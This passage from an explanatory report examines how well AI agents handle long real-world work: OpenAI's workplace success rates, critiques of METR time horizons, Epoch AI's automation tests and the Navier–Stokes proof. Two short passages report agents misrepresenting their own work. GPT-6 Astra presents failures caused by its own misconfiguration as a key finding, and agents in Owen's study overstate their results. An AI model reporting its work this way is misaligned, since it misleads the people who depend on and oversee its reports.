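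Such counts don't depend on finding and timing skilled people, which becomes very expensive for tasks of a week or more. They can also separate length from difficulty, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Human time combines the two. A task may take a person eight hours because it has hundreds of easy steps or because it needs one idea that is hard to find. An agent that fails the first kind of task may need better memory and checking, while one that fails the second may not be capable enough.

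But steps differ so much in size that an employer can't use a score on *UltraHorizon* to work out which jobs an agent could take over. A time horizon gives at least a rough idea of this for software work.

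## How well do agents do on long work outside benchmarks?

At work, people give agents tasks that nobody designed as tests. The request may be vague, the agent may need to know why a colleague made an earlier choice, and no program scores the result. There was little data on how agents do at such work until the autumn of 2026, when AI companies and research groups published figures on how well agents handle tasks from their own staff.

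### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 report, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

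OpenAI described its original method in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It analysed real sessions from its research organization, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. An AI agent judged whether each session achieved what the researcher wanted. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

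Leaving out uncertain cases can make a reported success rate quite inaccurate. Suppose agents clearly succeed on 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail on 40, while the other 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so its figures may not have exactly this weakness.

The September report also shows that over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If half of the successes still needed help in October, agents succeeded on about 70% of these tasks in total, twice the unassisted rate. This helps explain how OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

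The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve finished models. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, which would explain part of the difference.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents finish 60% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If the share of routine tasks rose from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

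An agent that fails on more than half of its tasks can still save time. Suppose that a researcher spends 10 minutes describing a three-hour task and 20 minutes checking the result, and that a failed attempt is worthless. With a 46% success rate, delegating the task saves an average of

0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours

or about 53 minutes. If checking takes 80 minutes, the researcher loses about 7 minutes on average. How useful an agent is therefore depends on how quickly people can recognize a bad result, as well as on how often it succeeds.

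OpenAI's researchers evidently think the trade is worthwhile. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

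Interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". In the cases OpenAI sampled, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Are benchmark horizons far too long?

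A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours looks low beside METR's finding that the best models can finish about a week of human work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the workplace data contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In Naam's comparison of the same models, the 80% horizon that benchmarks suggest is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's workplace data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's data, which come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

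The gap is even larger for the strongest model available on September 1. From benchmarks, Naam estimates its 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar answer. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month, with the time bands placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric means):

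| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely grows, which fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. But the 50% horizon more than doubles, and its doubling time would be about five months, not much longer than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. The 80% figures are less certain, because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands.

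The gap between benchmark and workplace is also smaller at 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. That is still a very large gap, and critics have offered several explanations for it.

#### Horizons estimated from another index

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, which Naam converts into a time horizon. An error in the conversion would change every ratio.

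Judging by METR's later results, the ratios of 133 and 177 probably overstate the gap, and 33 and 41 are more credible. In METR's earlier data, the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, close to the benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours implied by the ratio of 33. The ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would mean a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks, well above what METR reported for the best models in November.

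#### Different tasks and impossible requests

Real tasks are messier than METR's, and agents did worse on the messier tasks within METR's set. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Messiness explains part of the gap, which is consistent with Naam's argument because Naam thinks the benchmarks leave messiness out.

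Impossible requests are a more serious problem for the comparison. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to make an idea work that can't work. METR tries to exclude such tasks. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours on tasks that are possible. If 15% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall:

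0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

On a curve like METR's, the 80% horizon then falls from 2.5 hours to about 38 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only from 10 hours to 7. So a modest share of impossible requests could make agents look very unreliable at short tasks, especially at the success rate Naam uses. Nobody has published the share of impossible requests at OpenAI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

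#### Missing context

The most important objection is that the horizons may measure different people's time. METR times professionals who have never seen the project. OpenAI's September report estimates how long "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person already knows the code. If the estimates describe OpenAI's own staff, the two scales are very different. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a newcomer about one to three and a half hours.

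The table shows how much each of several assumptions would reduce the gap of 33 at OpenAI. The effects overlap, so they can't be multiplied together.

| Assumption | Benchmark horizon divided by workplace horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's human times are 2.3 times too long | 14 |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon is 30 minutes instead of 12 | 13 |
| 15% of OpenAI's requests are impossible | About 8 |
| OpenAI's times describe insiders, who work 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers | 2 to 7 |

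The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's estimate of how far errors in the human times could shift METR's horizons. An error in the other direction would widen the gap to 76. The second row reflects Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true at OpenAI, a slight improvement in the agents could move the workplace horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

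Missing context could account for most of the gap, but the workplace figures are just as relevant to an employer, who will compare the agent with employees who know the project. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably replace several hours of an experienced employee's work. The data are weaker evidence that the benchmarks are wrong about what agents can do when they have all the information they need.

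#### Is Anthropic ahead?

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so workplace data from those two companies don't show what the best agents can do. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a human. But an agent "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into an unassisted success rate. Claude also produced some of the ratings.

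METR also examined Anthropic's progress and found in November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of the increase, but this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and Naam criticizes the company for publishing less than its rivals. The result may show that agents speed up research, but it doesn't measure how long they can work without help.

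### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, avoided some of these problems by testing agents on work whose standards its staff knew well. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch assessed the results against lists of requirements that its employees' work would also have to meet.

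*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the tasks' requirements on average. The work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% is not the share of its work that Epoch could hand over. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

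Even a much higher score could leave most tasks unfinished. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. Someone would have to find out which requirements it had missed.

An early mistake can shape the rest of a project. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing crashed, and a reader who hadn't checked the settings could have found the report convincing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

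*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the newest, on Epoch's tasks. All six still fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

However, the average score understates what agents can do for Epoch. The researchers removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once agents can do it, agents will always look incapable on the remaining tasks, even as they take over more of the work.

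### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR added work of this kind to its tests in November. Kinniment and colleagues studied abilities that matter for automating AI research, including some that a program can't easily score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

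To design a useful evaluation, an agent has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without the ability being tested. A bad choice may become obvious only after someone has built and run the whole test. Scoring an argument takes much less work, but neither task has an answer key. Agents' poor results on both suggest that the length of the work is only part of the difficulty.

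The models are improving at design. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This can be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, because a competent design may still add nothing that METR's researchers need. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The ratings depend on expert opinion, and "borderline" can't be converted into hours of human work.

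### Open-ended AI research

Two other studies gave agents more of a research project to complete. In one of them, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the models couldn't recall them. The agents did all the engineering on both projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and the study dates from July, but it shows that agents can do every practical step of a project without reaching a result that experts accept.

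Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a method for training AI models. Epoch AI chose a method that humans had recently developed and that two of the models had never seen, then measured how much of its benefit the agents' own methods achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. If the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, the agents' methods would raise it to 43 and 40.4.

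The agents also overstated their achievements in their reports, so a reader has to repeat or inspect the experiments to find out how little the new method helps. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

These agents could run experiments and measure the results, so they had feedback. But the measurements only showed how well a method worked, and the agents still had to decide which methods were worth trying. Many poor ideas produce a small gain, and an agent can spend its whole budget refining one of them.

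### The Navier–Stokes proof

Agents did far better on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month.

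A computer checked the proof. This requires the proof to be written in a formal language with fixed rules, so that a program can reject any step that breaks them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't have to check thousands of lines of reasoning.

This kind of checking removes several obstacles that agents face in other long work. An agent can't mistake a faulty proof for a finished one. Once the program has accepted an intermediate result, other agents can build on it without inheriting a hidden error, so mistakes don't accumulate as they do in unchecked work. The agent also doesn't need to remember how it reached that result.

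Informal proofs lack this protection. On October 6, OpenAI released a larger set of mathematical results, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others. The Rundown AI attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that undermined an argument and other work that depended on it.

Checking also makes it practical to run thousands of attempts. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is

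1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995%

About ten agents would succeed, and the program would pick out their proofs from thousands of failures. Sorting 10,000 business plans would be impractical because people would have to judge each one. The calculation overstates the benefit if agents tend to make the same mistakes, because thousands of agents following the same bad idea would do little better than one.

The agents in this example work separately, but those on the Navier–Stokes problem may have divided it, with some proving intermediate results that others used. Either way, the size of the effort doesn't show that any one agent stayed coherent for a long time. If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. But no agent could have worked for more than 88 hours, and many may have handled only small parts of the problem. The totals would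 be the same whether each agent followed one plan for days or started afresh every hour from a list of checked results.

It is also unclear how much of the approach came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced the model. The dispute doesn't affect the proof's correctness. But if Buckmaster is right, people helped choose the direction, and the proof is weaker evidence that agents can do so themselves.
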